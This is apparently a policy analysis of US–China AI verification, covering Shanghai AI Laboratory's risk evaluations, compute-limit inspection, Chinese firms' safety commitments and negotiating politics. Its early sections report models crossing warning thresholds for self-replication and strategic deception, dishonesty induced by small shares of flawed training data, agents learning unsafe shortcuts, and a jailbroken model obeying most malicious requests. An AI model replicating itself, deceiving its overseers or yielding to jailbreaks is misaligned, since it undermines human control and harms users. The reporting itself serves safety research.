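Shanghai AI Laboratory has published some of the most detailed Chinese evaluations. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven kinds of risk. The laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception.

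The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), examined eight Chinese and five American models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-max, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It revisited five of the seven risks, leaving out biological and chemical weapons and collusion between agents.

To test hacking, the researchers asked AI agents in an isolated computer system to break into servers and find a hidden piece of text. Models with stronger general reasoning did better. They solved easy and medium tasks quickly but failed those that needed long plans or complex reverse engineering, and they often could not recover from a first mistake. The researchers also expanded a more realistic test of autonomous attacks to 32 environments.

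In the deception experiment, the researchers trained models further on data that contained a small share of flawed examples, then checked whether the models became dishonest on unrelated subjects. A share of 1–5% was enough to make them dishonest. Removing some of the flawed examples helped only slightly, which suggests that an agreement on testing would have to cover later modifications of a model as well as its first release.

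With one training method, models changed their opinions up to 62.36% less when manipulated. Agents that stored memories and made their own tools sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts, and written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. But agents that interacted with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI, did not clearly become less safe.

The hacking results quickly became outdated. By September, TC260 was reporting that advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks without help. Concordia AI had also found in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Shanghai's work is useful for verification mainly because foreign laboratories could repeat much of it, but it cannot show what a Chinese company has kept inside its own data centres.

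### Checking a limit on large training runs

A limit on training would reach those data centres. Take a rule that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train one model. The number is only an example, but the calculation shows what inspectors would have to measure:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed × seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, would reach the limit in about 289 days. Ten such clusters working together would reach it in about 29 days, with each doing a tenth of the work.

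China has not publicly assigned any body to check compliance with such a rule. The table lists organisations that could do it, judging by their current work.

| Step | Who could do it in China | Whose consent it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres and chips | NDRC and MIIT, with CAICT checking the figures | Provinces and owners; security agencies for sensitive sites |
| Check how chips are used | CAICT and CNCERT, using a TC260 standard | CAC and Ministry of State Security, if foreigners install or read the equipment |
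| Inspect training records | CAC, with engineers from a laboratory | The developer; security agencies before foreigners see data or code |
| Protect secrets | TC260 for the procedure, CAICT for testing the equipment | CAC, Ministry of State Security and the state secrets administration |

To declare its data centres, the government would list each large site, its chips and its owner. The NDRC knows about projects it has approved, but smaller sites and rented chips could be missing from its records. Companies that hold American chips obtained in breach of export controls would have a further reason not to report them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates accounting for the use of known data centres from showing that nobody has hidden others. Electricity records and chip sales could help with the latter, though neither would reliably reveal many small sites.

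**Checking chip use.** Inspectors must distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model for users. The same study describes features inside chips that log their activity, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so another method is to limit the connections between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this promising and relatively hard to fake, but notes many drawbacks. A developer could split a training run across several sites, and the limit would need regular revision because better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computing can do.

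Neither government would readily trust the other's chips. The CAC summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors, and TC260's framework lists such backdoors as a risk. An American inspector would have similar doubts about logs from a Huawei chip. Separate sensors that both countries had built and examined might be easier to accept.

**Inspecting records.** A developer would keep its code, a record of its data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors could pick a stage at random, rerun it and check the result against the one declared. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes both these reruns and continuous on-site monitoring, which it compares to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Shanghai AI Laboratory has engineers who could do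 the reruns, but a company might object to showing its methods to a laboratory that competes with it. The CAC would also need a new legal power to inspect the records of models that are never released to the public.

**Protecting secrets.** The rerun could take place on a sealed computer inside the developer's data centre, so no weights or training data would have to leave the building. Inspectors from both countries would examine the computer beforehand, and it would report only whether the records matched and how much computing the run had used. Chinese officials could still treat the data centre's location or number of chips as secret, so the security agencies would have to agree in advance on what the computer may reveal. If they could refuse case by case, they could block any inspection likely to find a violation.

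### Military computing

This system would not cover the PLA's own data centres, because none of the civilian bodies can inspect them or demand their records. This is a serious gap, because China could obey the limit at every civilian site and still carry out a larger run at a military one. The United States could do the same in a Pentagon facility.

The two countries could narrow the gap without opening military sites. If inspectors knew how many advanced chips China had made and imported, they could subtract those at declared civilian sites to estimate how many were elsewhere. The estimate would be rough, since smuggled chips would not appear in the import figures and broken ones would still count. It might at least show whether there were enough unaccounted-for chips for a prohibited training run.

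Civilian data centres that rent computing to the PLA would be harder to deal with. An inspector might find a large encrypted job and be told that it was a military secret. The agreement would have to either keep military work out of inspected sites or count the computing it uses without revealing its purpose. The CAC could write either rule for the companies, but only the CMC could make the PLA follow it.

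## What Chinese AI companies have promised and how the state directs them

No Chinese rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities if it uses the model only internally, so no ministry can yet promise the Americans that such tests will happen. The developer could make that promise itself, because it knows when training ends, has the model on its own computers and can wait before releasing it.

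Chinese AI companies have made public safety promises, some of which go further than the regulations. Most of the companies that signed these promises have published little evidence that they are keeping them. The state has many ways to change what a company does.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies accepted voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among them. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model, in extreme cases, if they could not reduce its risks enough. The organisers had also approached other Chinese companies. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) did not think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest.

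Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, later joined the list. The British government added new names on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, and MLex (2025) noted the larger Chinese presence.

By then China had its own version. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that MIIT guides, released the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Zhipu.ai signed both documents.

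| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese signatories | Zhipu.ai in May 2024; MiniMax and 01.AI by February 2025 | 17 companies in December 2024 |
| Testing | Look for severe risks, including by attacking one's own model | Similar |
| Limits | Define intolerable risks and do not deploy a model that exceeds them | None |
| Publication | A safety framework explaining how the company assesses risks and when it would hold a model back | Information about models' abilities and limitations |
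| Organisation | Assign responsibility for safety inside the company | Set up a safety and risk management team |
| Security | Protect unreleased models | Broader duties to protect data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate promise | Take appropriate safety measures |

Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one because the wording was so similar. The most important difference is that the Chinese text lacks the Seoul text's limits. A company that signed only the Chinese version could test a model, find that it helps people make biological weapons and release it anyway without clearly breaking its word. Singer suggested that the government wanted to show support for the industry at the time, and that firm limits might have looked too restrictive.

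The alliance's promises sometimes become law. Singer traced parts of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and a pledge the alliance produced in 2019 and 2020. After two years, the 2024 commitments have not led to a binding rule.

### Evidence that companies are keeping their promises

The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. By the end of 2025, the American evaluation group METR had counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind, and none was Chinese. Of the three Chinese signatories, Z.ai seems to have come closest to publishing one, with a guide to open-weight risks that it wrote with Concordia AI in 2026.

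The alliance followed up on the Chinese commitments by asking companies to report on their own work. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large signatories described how they had carried out the promises they made seven months earlier. Nobody outside the companies had checked these accounts.

DeepSeek published safety test results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, but it had released the model's weights eight months earlier. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably better when DeepSeek's separate filter checked the conversation. People who download the model can run it without the filter.

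The same month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a newer version of R1. When its testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested for comparison. The Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but anyone with enough computing power could download the same weights and repeat the test.

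SemiAnalysis's finding that Chinese companies publish safety results for very few models overstates the problem. Nine companies cannot have produced 857 flagship models, so the total must include many small or slightly modified versions that developers would be less likely to test separately. The scarcity of results by launch day is more worrying, because a foreign government would need them most then.

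The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked a panel of experts to grade AI developers in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and openness. On the panel's scale, an F is near zero, a D is around one and an A is around four.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− (0.98) |
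| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Anthropic, the highest scorer | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |

The institute acknowledged that its method favours companies that publish their own policies. Fewer companies do so in China, where developers also face more binding rules. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy more than a lack of testing, since Chinese companies report some results to the CAC without publishing them. Z.ai also scored slightly higher than Meta in December 2025, so weak disclosure is not unique to Chinese companies.

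### How officials influence companies

The CAC's filing system is the state's most regular means of control, but officials often rely on meetings or phone calls. In August 2025, regulators summoned Tencent, ByteDance and other companies to ask why they were buying Nvidia's H20 chips when Chinese ones were available. Reuters reported a few weeks later that the companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, so they evidently felt able to resist the pressure. The CAC then told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia model, according to the Financial Times.

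The Party also has organisations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three Party members work, and the Company Law requires companies to accommodate it. The Party committee of a state-owned company discusses major decisions before the board does. Committees in private companies have no comparable formal role, but officials can use them to learn what the company is doing and to pass on their wishes. There is no public evidence that a Party committee has decided whether a private developer should release a model.

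State investors can gain influence with very little money. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary, which let it appoint a director. City governments invest on a larger scale. In March 2025, funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu.ai. Government offices and state-owned companies are also important customers, so a developer that angers officials risks losing contracts. But a city that owns part of a developer wants it to grow, and may not welcome an order from Beijing to delay a product.

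China's limits on travel by AI staff could affect an agreement with the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links to a later report that China had extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private firms. If the two governments agreed to compare testing methods, some of the engineers who understand the Chinese tests best might need permission to take part.

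### The debate over foreign access

In June and early July 2026, MOFCOM talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about foreign access to their open and closed models, including some not yet released, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One of the report's three sources said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund start-ups. Two sources cautioned that the limits on foreign access might apply only to future models.

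A group of legal experts had already proposed a system in May, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced technology, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive frontier models or letting them leave China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary, which gave the idea some standing but did not make it policy.

In public, however, Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI at the Shanghai AI conference later in July, Quartz reported. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes open development and rapid adoption as China's answer to its shortage of advanced chips. Closing the best models to foreigners would have damaged that strategy and China's standing among the developing countries it was recruiting for WAICO.

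The draft export controls of 16 October were much milder than the strictest ideas from the summer because they would grant automatic licences for open-source releases. Xinhua reported that exports for cooperation among WAICO members would get additional help. The state media account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that officials had started work on the draft in the first half of the year. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that the technical limits had changed repeatedly since an early version, and that the final draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. The exemptions support the lawyers' description, though a state media account has reason to describe the process as harmonious.

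The draft's thresholds for what counts as advanced include more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters and performance among the world's top ten, according to Yuyuan Tantian. California's frontier model law, SB 53, uses the same computing threshold, so the two countries may be closer to a shared definition than their talks suggest.

An efficient developer could stay well below that figure. A common estimate for the computing that goes into training is:

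operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token, or word fragment) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A ranking by performance would catch more models like V3, but officials would have to choose which ranking to use, and different developers do well on different rankings.

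The thresholds are meant more to protect China's technological lead than to prevent accidents. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministry would take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced. Under that policy, a model that can break into hospital networks could come off the list when better models appear, even though it would be just as dangerous.

On 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the temporary registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. AsiaOne's headline, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), called this an approval, while Chinese reports called it a registration. The difference matters because MOFCOM said it wanted the registrations partly to gauge demand for exports, and nothing suggests that it tested the models for dangerous abilities.

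MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). MOFCOM can therefore learn of a release in advance, which would be useful if China promised to warn the United States about one. A start-up founder told 财联社 that small companies previously had to guess what the rules allowed and often held back.

The government has decided to register exports and proposed licensing some of them, but it has not closed China's best models to foreigners. MOFCOM had apparently not published a final catalogue by early December, and it could still tighten the draft.

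### Models that anyone can download

Beijing cannot recall the weights that developers have already published. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download while MOFCOM was taking comments on its draft, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted.

DeepSeek's V4, a published model, performed about as well as American models released in February and March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Newer American models are now well ahead, but a model does not have to be the world's best to help someone attack a poorly defended network.

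A useful promise about open weights would therefore have to take effect before publication. A developer could test the model as an attacker would use it, after removing the safeguards and training it further on harmful material. It could then offer the model only through its own servers for a few weeks, so that it could watch for misuse and shut the service down if needed. If nothing serious happened, it could publish the weights. The promise in the Chinese commitments to take "appropriate" measures does not require any of this. MOFCOM's registration form does not help much either, because applicants use it to name who will receive the technology, and anyone can receive an open release.

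Openness does make a promise easier to check. Yuyuan Tantian argued that testing a model costs far less than training one, and that open weights let researchers around the world reproduce safety problems. The American testers of R1 could show that the model was unsafe, but not whether DeepSeek had known this before releasing it.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that state support had played a substantial part in the success of China's open models but might not continue. If developers kept their best models closed, fewer dangerous weights would circulate, but foreign governments would know much less about what Chinese companies could do.

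### Do company promises add anything?

One view is that company promises add very little, because the state can make any Chinese company comply. Officials can block a chatbot, refuse an export licence, keep an engineer from travelling or cancel a contract. They could also make a company break its word. If Alibaba promised to show American testers an unreleased model, the Ministry of State Security could forbid it. On this view, Washington should get the promise from the government and let Beijing deal with the companies.

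The opposing view is that companies and local governments can resist or delay state directives. The technology companies kept seeking Nvidia's chips after officials questioned them, and developers seem to have won real concessions on export controls. City governments have invested in these businesses and compete to attract them. Beijing also depends on the developers for technical knowledge, so it may not recognise a danger until a company reports it.

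The sale of Manus is a good test of both views. Manus, an AI agent developer with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. At the end of December the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. MOFCOM said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment. In April the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the $2 billion purchase, and by July the authorities were investigating Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad, Reuters reported.

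Chinese companies sometimes act against the state's wishes, as Manus did when it moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta. Its founders either misjudged how officials would react or thought the move would protect the company from them. The NDRC intervened anyway, even after Meta had announced the deal. No local government is known to have defended the sale, so the case offers little evidence about whether cities resist central decisions.

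For AI safety, the most important fact is that the NDRC's order came about four months after the announcement. Meta can give back shares, but its engineers will keep what they learned in the meantime. Officials would be in a worse position if a developer published dangerous weights, because people around the world would have copies within hours.

Beijing's power to punish a company after it releases a model is a poor substitute for the company's promise to test the model and report the results beforehand. Such a promise would be worth more if the CAC or MIIT publicly endorsed it, allowed the company to share specified results with foreigners and penalised any missed test. Z.ai would be a reasonable company to start with, since it has signed both sets of commitments and already works with outside safety researchers.

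## Whether the division of authority is a real constraint or a tactic

A Chinese negotiator who says he must consult Beijing may lack the authority to agree, or he may hope that the Americans will lower their demands while they wait. Patience and technical work with the ministries could help in the first case but would reward stalling in the second.

On civilian AI, most of the evidence suggests that the division of authority is a real constraint, made worse for some years by senior leaders' lack of interest. On military AI, the division constrains everyone except Xi, who could send an officer to the talks whenever he wanted.

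### The case for a real constraint

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed the theory of fragmented authoritarianism in a 1988 book on Chinese energy policy, and Lieberthal restated it in the introduction to *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992). In their account, many bodies below the very top share authority over a subject and none can command the others, so each has something close to a veto. They bargain until they reach a policy that all can accept. The leaders still have some power, but the ministries shape the information they receive and how their decisions are carried out.

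A dispute over dams shows how a weak agency can contest a stronger one's decision. In August 2003 the NDRC took two days to approve a plan for 13 hydropower stations in the Nu River area of south-western China. Officials at the much weaker environmental agency objected and recruited scientists, journalists and activists. Six months later Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the project. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha, 2009) used the case to revise the theory, arguing that the bargaining now included outsiders who had learned its rules.

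Mertha found the same thing in foreign trade. In 2001 Huang Fajing, a cigarette lighter maker in Wenzhou, learned that the European Union was planning a child-safety standard that would hurt his exports. Officials turned him away because lighters had no strategic importance. After he organised a conference and attracted press coverage, a new trade ministry bureau looking for its first case took up his. In 2003 three of the seven members of China's delegation to Europe came from industry. European officials would have been wrong to see a national strategy behind the Chinese position.

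If AI policy works like this, Chinese negotiators arrive with narrow mandates because each ministry has approved only what it can accept. If the Americans then propose something unexpected, the negotiators have to go home and bargain with the ministries again. Jones and Hameiri's *Fractured China* (2021) extends the argument to foreign policy in general. An article in UnHerd goes further and claims that the Foreign Ministry does not control Chinese foreign policy.

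Wang Shaoguang and Fan Peng, two Chinese political scientists, described a similar process more favourably in 2013. They argued that ministries adjust to one another through consultation until all can support the result. Their main example, the health reform of 2009, involved more than a dozen ministries and took almost three years. An AI agreement that took that long to negotiate would probably be out of date by the time it was signed.

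Lieberthal acknowledged that the theory rested overwhelmingly on research into economic bodies, and that no scholar had systematic access to officials of ministerial rank or above. It therefore fits MIIT and the NDRC better than the Ministry of State Security or the PLA. It also dates from a period of decentralisation, which Xi has tried to reverse. *China's Governance in the New Era of Xi Jinping* describes his goal as "fused authoritarianism", in which a disciplined Party is fully loyal to its leader.

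Xi does not seem to have ended the division of authority. *China's foreign and security policy institutions and decision-making under Xi Jinping* (2021) concludes that coordination has improved but the system remains fragmented. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, examined military-civil fusion, Xi's policy of joining military and civilian industry. Xi has chaired a commission for it since 2017, yet the military, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the agency that supervises state companies still did not appear to want the same things. Lim thought it too early to say whether the theory of fragmented authoritarianism had failed.

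### The case for a tactic

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why a negotiator might want less authority. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer sends an agent who may pay at most $16,000, and the buyer's directors cannot meet to raise the limit for months. If the seller knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the agent gets the house for $16,000. An agent who was free to pay more would probably have had to pay more.

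In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) applied this logic to governments, which have to reach one agreement abroad and another at home. He called the set of deals a government could get accepted at home its "win-set". Suppose the United States would accept any deadline of up to 72 hours for reporting an AI accident, while China's ministries would accept any deadline of 24 hours or more. Both sides would accept anything from 24 to 72 hours. If the Chinese delegates convince the Americans that MIIT will reject anything under 60 hours, the deal will fall between 60 and 72. If they say that MIIT insists on 96, there will be no deal.

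Putnam added that a country might bargain better if its chief negotiator were "a mere clerk". On this view, China sent a director-general to Geneva in 2024 because he could listen to American demands but had no power to accept them. If Xi had wanted a deal, he could have appointed someone to make it, as he did with Meng Jianzhu in 2015. Rush Doshi came close to this view when he complained that Beijing limited the talks by sending its Foreign Ministry, though he did not mention Schelling's tactic.

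Monique Taylor and Jeremy Garlick make a broader version of the argument in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation*. They think China's leaders set the goals and let ministries, companies and the military pursue them flexibly within unwritten limits. They also think inconsistent behaviour is often deliberate and meant to disorientate rivals, and their examples include island-building in the South China Sea and energy diplomacy. But agencies can share a long-term goal and still fight over who tests a model. And if both order and disorder count as signs of a plan, it is hard to say what evidence would show that there isn't one.

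Schelling's own conditions are a bigger problem for the tactical reading. For the tactic to work, the other side must be able to see the limit and believe it is hard to change. Chinese ministries hide their disputes, and no Chinese official is publicly known to have told the Americans that MIIT or the army would block an AI agreement. Putnam also thought diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship would find it harder to plead domestic pressure, because foreigners assume the leader could overrule it.

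The division of authority can be both a tactic and a real constraint. Ma, now at Peking University, argues in *Guardians and Gridlocks* that autocrats deliberately divide authority over resources among many bodies because this makes it harder for them to interfere later, so other members of the elite can trust their promises. Ma was writing about domestic politics, but the argument applies here too. Xi may have chosen the division and still be unable to undo it easily.

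### Indifference and fear

Beijing may not have valued an AI deal enough to make its ministries settle their differences. Jake Sullivan's account supports this explanation, since he describes Chinese leaders who found American worries abstract. So does Putnam's theory that a government will accept fewer deals when it loses little by having none.

Alternatively, Xi may have centralised so much that officials are afraid to decide anything. Tsang and Cheung describe how he took personal control of the bodies that make foreign policy, and Inkstick's *Chinese Foreign Policy Under Xi* reports that he values diplomats' loyalty over their professionalism. Xi has complained about officials who act only after he sends written instructions. Lieberthal noted that in the 1980s leaders purged fewer people for backing losing proposals and officials argued more boldly. The political scientist Erik Wang found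 that anti-corruption investigations made local officials propose fewer land developments, which suggests that fear can slow even routine work. Zhuoran Li argued in The Diplomat that even Xi cannot fully implement his preferences, and frightened subordinates could be one reason.

| Explanation | Delegations | Delays | Contradictory statements | Once Xi decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real constraint | Several ministries with narrow instructions | Longer when more bodies share a subject, even on things China wants | Ministries defend their own interests, sometimes at China's expense | Quick signature, slow and uneven enforcement |
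| Tactic | Junior negotiators who stress their limits | Mostly on American requests, until China gets its price | Leave China a way out | Quick action by every ministry |
| Low priority | Officials who handle general relations | Long pauses with little activity | Few, because statements stay vague | Ministries settle disputes they had left open |
| Fear | Officials who keep to approved wording | On everything, even where ministries agree | Few, because everyone repeats the leader | Slogans spread fast, but details wait for more orders |

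Many observations fit more than one explanation, and Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell a deliberate tactic from an accident. Trade and climate negotiations help distinguish between them because China put one senior person in charge of each, which removed the problem of a weak delegation.

### Liu He and He Lifeng on trade

Vice-Premier Liu He, a Politburo member who ran the office of Xi's economic commission, travelled to Washington in 2018 as Xi's special envoy. By the spring of 2019 he and the Americans had a draft agreement of about 150 pages. In early May the Americans said China had sent back the draft with its promises to change Chinese laws deleted, and talks broke down.

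Liu may have offered more than others in Beijing would accept. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a negotiator cannot deliver what he has promised. Xi may also have changed his mind, or hoped to improve the terms at the last moment. If it was a tactic, it was expensive, because the United States raised its tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to 25% within days.

Liu signed a smaller "Phase One" agreement at the White House in January 2020. China revised its patent law that October and opened its financial sector further. But according to the economist Chad Bown, it bought none of the extra $200 billion of American exports it had promised to buy over two years. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall.

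The agreement also left out industrial subsidies, state-owned companies and most rules on data. Those subjects involve the NDRC, the CAC and the agency that supervises state companies. Ministerial resistance is one possible reason for the omissions. Another is that the leadership itself considers subsidies and state companies essential to its economic model.

The record of Liu's successor, He Lifeng, gives the tactical reading more support. In Geneva in May 2025, he and Bessent agreed on a truce that cut tariffs of more than 100% on both sides. Within weeks the Americans complained that China was releasing rare-earth magnets too slowly. A quarrel between ministries is a poor explanation, because MOFCOM, which issues the export licences, also supports He in the talks. Beijing probably wanted to keep some pressure on Washington.

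On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM greatly widened its rare-earth export controls. Bessent suggested that Li Chenggang, a vice-minister of commerce, might have gone rogue. Yet Li was negotiating again later that month, and the ministry suspended the new controls eight days after Xi met Trump in Busan on 30 October. Li would hardly have kept his role if he had defied the leadership, and the ministry's quick reversal indicates that it was under the leadership's control.

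China used rare earths as leverage by showing that it could act, which differs from Schelling's case of a negotiator who gains by showing that he can't. The speed in Busan still matters, because one ministry could carry out that decision alone, while frontier models involve at least five ministries.

Deliveries remained a problem even after the leaders agreed. In September 2026, Washington was still pressing Beijing over magnets and other critical minerals, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

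### Xie Zhenhua on climate

Xie Zhenhua ranked below both vice-premiers but knew his subject far better. He had headed China's environmental agency and then served as a vice-chairman of the NDRC, which was in charge of climate policy at the time. He could therefore negotiate abroad and argue with the economic planners at home. He and his American counterpart, Todd Stern, helped prepare the November 2014 announcement in which Xi said China's emissions would peak around 2030. The Paris Agreement followed a year later.

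In 2018 the government moved climate policy to a new environment ministry with much less influence over energy. Xie came back as special envoy in 2021 to work with John Kerry, and in Glasgow that November the two announced that China would draw up a national plan on methane. The environment ministry and ten other bodies published the plan two years later, without a target for China's total methane emissions. The theory of fragmented authoritarianism would predict this omission, since each body could remove whatever it disliked.

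Xie had little control over coal. After power shortages in 2021, Chinese authorities approved about 100 gigawatts of new coal plants in 2022, roughly four times as much as the year before. The planners, the provinces and the state power companies made those decisions. Leaders in Beijing also wanted secure electricity, so the provinces were not simply defying them.

American officials had long asked China to stop building coal plants abroad, and in September 2021 Xi told the United Nations that China would start no new ones. The NDRC and three other ministries issued guidance to that effect six months later. Several bodies had to agree, but in this case they did so fairly quickly once Xi had settled the main question.

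Xie could not protect his climate talks with the United States from an unrelated dispute. China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed that November, and a year later Xie and Kerry agreed that both countries' next climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases. Xi announced such a target for China in September 2025.

The trade and climate cases suggest that China's system allows Beijing to appoint an effective negotiator when it wants one. But Liu and Xie achieved most where one ministry could act or Xi had already decided. When other powerful bodies had to give something up, China's promises were vague or late, even though the negotiators were capable and the delay had no obvious benefit to China.

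### Civilian AI

Delays inside China are the best evidence that divided authority is a real constraint in civilian AI. The State Council dropped the AI law from its plans in 2025, although Xi had asked for faster lawmaking. The negotiating tactics that Schelling and Putnam describe cannot explain this, because China was not negotiating the law with a foreign government. Disagreement among ministries can explain it, although the leadership's wish to help its AI industry probably contributed.

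The evidence from delegations is more mixed. China sent officials from six bodies to Geneva in 2024, and in July 2026 it reportedly needed another month to choose which ministries would attend the new dialogue. Both facts fit with bargaining among bodies of equal rank. But China then sent a vice-premier, which weakens the suggestion that Beijing deliberately keeps officials with authority out of AI talks.

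He Lifeng's position does not show that AI had become a high priority. The Straits Times reported, in *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet* (2026), that the two were due to spend one day in New York preparing possible agreements on trade, AI and other issues.

Chinese government bodies have made hardly any contradictory statements, so such statements are little help in judging whether the division of authority is a real constraint or a tactic. MOFCOM and the Foreign Ministry differed in how much they said about the dialogue in the autumn of 2026, but their statements were compatible.

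Fear does not explain officials' behavior in this field well. According to lawyers who took part, officials repeatedly changed the technical limits in the draft export controls after discussions with companies. People who are too frightened to decide do not usually bargain in such detail. Fear could still affect the dialogue, where an official who reveals too much to an American risks being accused of leaking secrets.

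The most convincing explanation for the failure to hold a second round in 2024 is that the talks were a low priority for China. It had little to gain from another meeting, so it had little reason to force its ministries to agree.

That explanation is weaker in 2026, since Xi has called for human control of AI at two summits and TC260 has published detailed warnings about models that escape. The incident channel is now a fair test. Xi has approved it, but in mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff it, EconoTimes reported. China may not be solely responsible for the delay, because Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to a November report on ChinaTechNews.com. American agencies are also divided over what they want from China.

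If the channel still has no Chinese office responsible for it in spring 2027, even though Chinese trade officials have carried out the tariff cuts agreed at the same summit, a dispute over who should run it would become a likely explanation. If Beijing offers to open the channel in return for easier access to chips, the delay would look much more like a tactic.

Divided ministries can even make an agreement easier. Putnam found that leaders at the 1978 Bonn economic summit made ambitious promises because officials in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not win the argument at home alone. Some CAC officials may want tests for dangerous abilities that MIIT considers bad for the industry. An American proposal for such tests, with matching duties for American companies, could help those officials. It would help less if it looked like an attempt to slow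 China down, because officials who supported it would seem disloyal.

### Military AI

The theory of fragmented authoritarianism only partly fits the PLA, which Lieberthal called "virtually a separate state within the Chinese system". The PLA does not need to bargain with MIIT or the CAC over its weapons, and neither can veto its plans. A diplomat or vice-premier who says he cannot discuss AI in nuclear command is therefore telling the truth.

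Xi cannot use the division of authority as an excuse, because as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) he could send a senior officer to the talks or give the diplomats a position to present. In 1998 and 2014 China let defence ministers who sat on the CMC sign agreements with the Pentagon. The promise on nuclear weapons in Lima shows that the leadership can approve a sentence on military AI when it wants to. The army's absence from the AI talks is more likely a choice than a result of how authority is divided.

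The choice is not necessarily a bargaining tactic of the kind Schelling described. When China has broken off such talks, it has usually blamed disputes over Taiwan and has not claimed that the PLA would refuse to obey. In these cases China refuses openly, and the Americans could not overcome that by finding a better-placed counterpart.

The PLA might still have an informal veto if Xi were unwilling to overrule his generals. Putnam mentions the Japanese military's special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. The PLA has no such role under China's treaty law. Xi has also removed five of the other six members of the Central Military Commission he appointed in 2022, so he could probably impose a limit on AI that his officers dislike. He may not want one, since the PLA expects AI to help it against a stronger opponent.

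Fear is more likely to be a real constraint in military AI than in civilian AI. After the purges, Xi may have the power to agree to a limit but nobody willing to work out the details or tell him it would be safe to accept.

The dialogue on nuclear risks that Xi, Trump and Putin promised in Shenzhen could help distinguish between these explanations. If Xi sends officers from the Joint Staff Department or the Rocket Force who are allowed to discuss early-warning software, the army's earlier absence will look like a matter of priorities. If he sends only diplomats and they refer every question to Beijing, the Americans will have good reason to conclude that he does not yet want an agreement.
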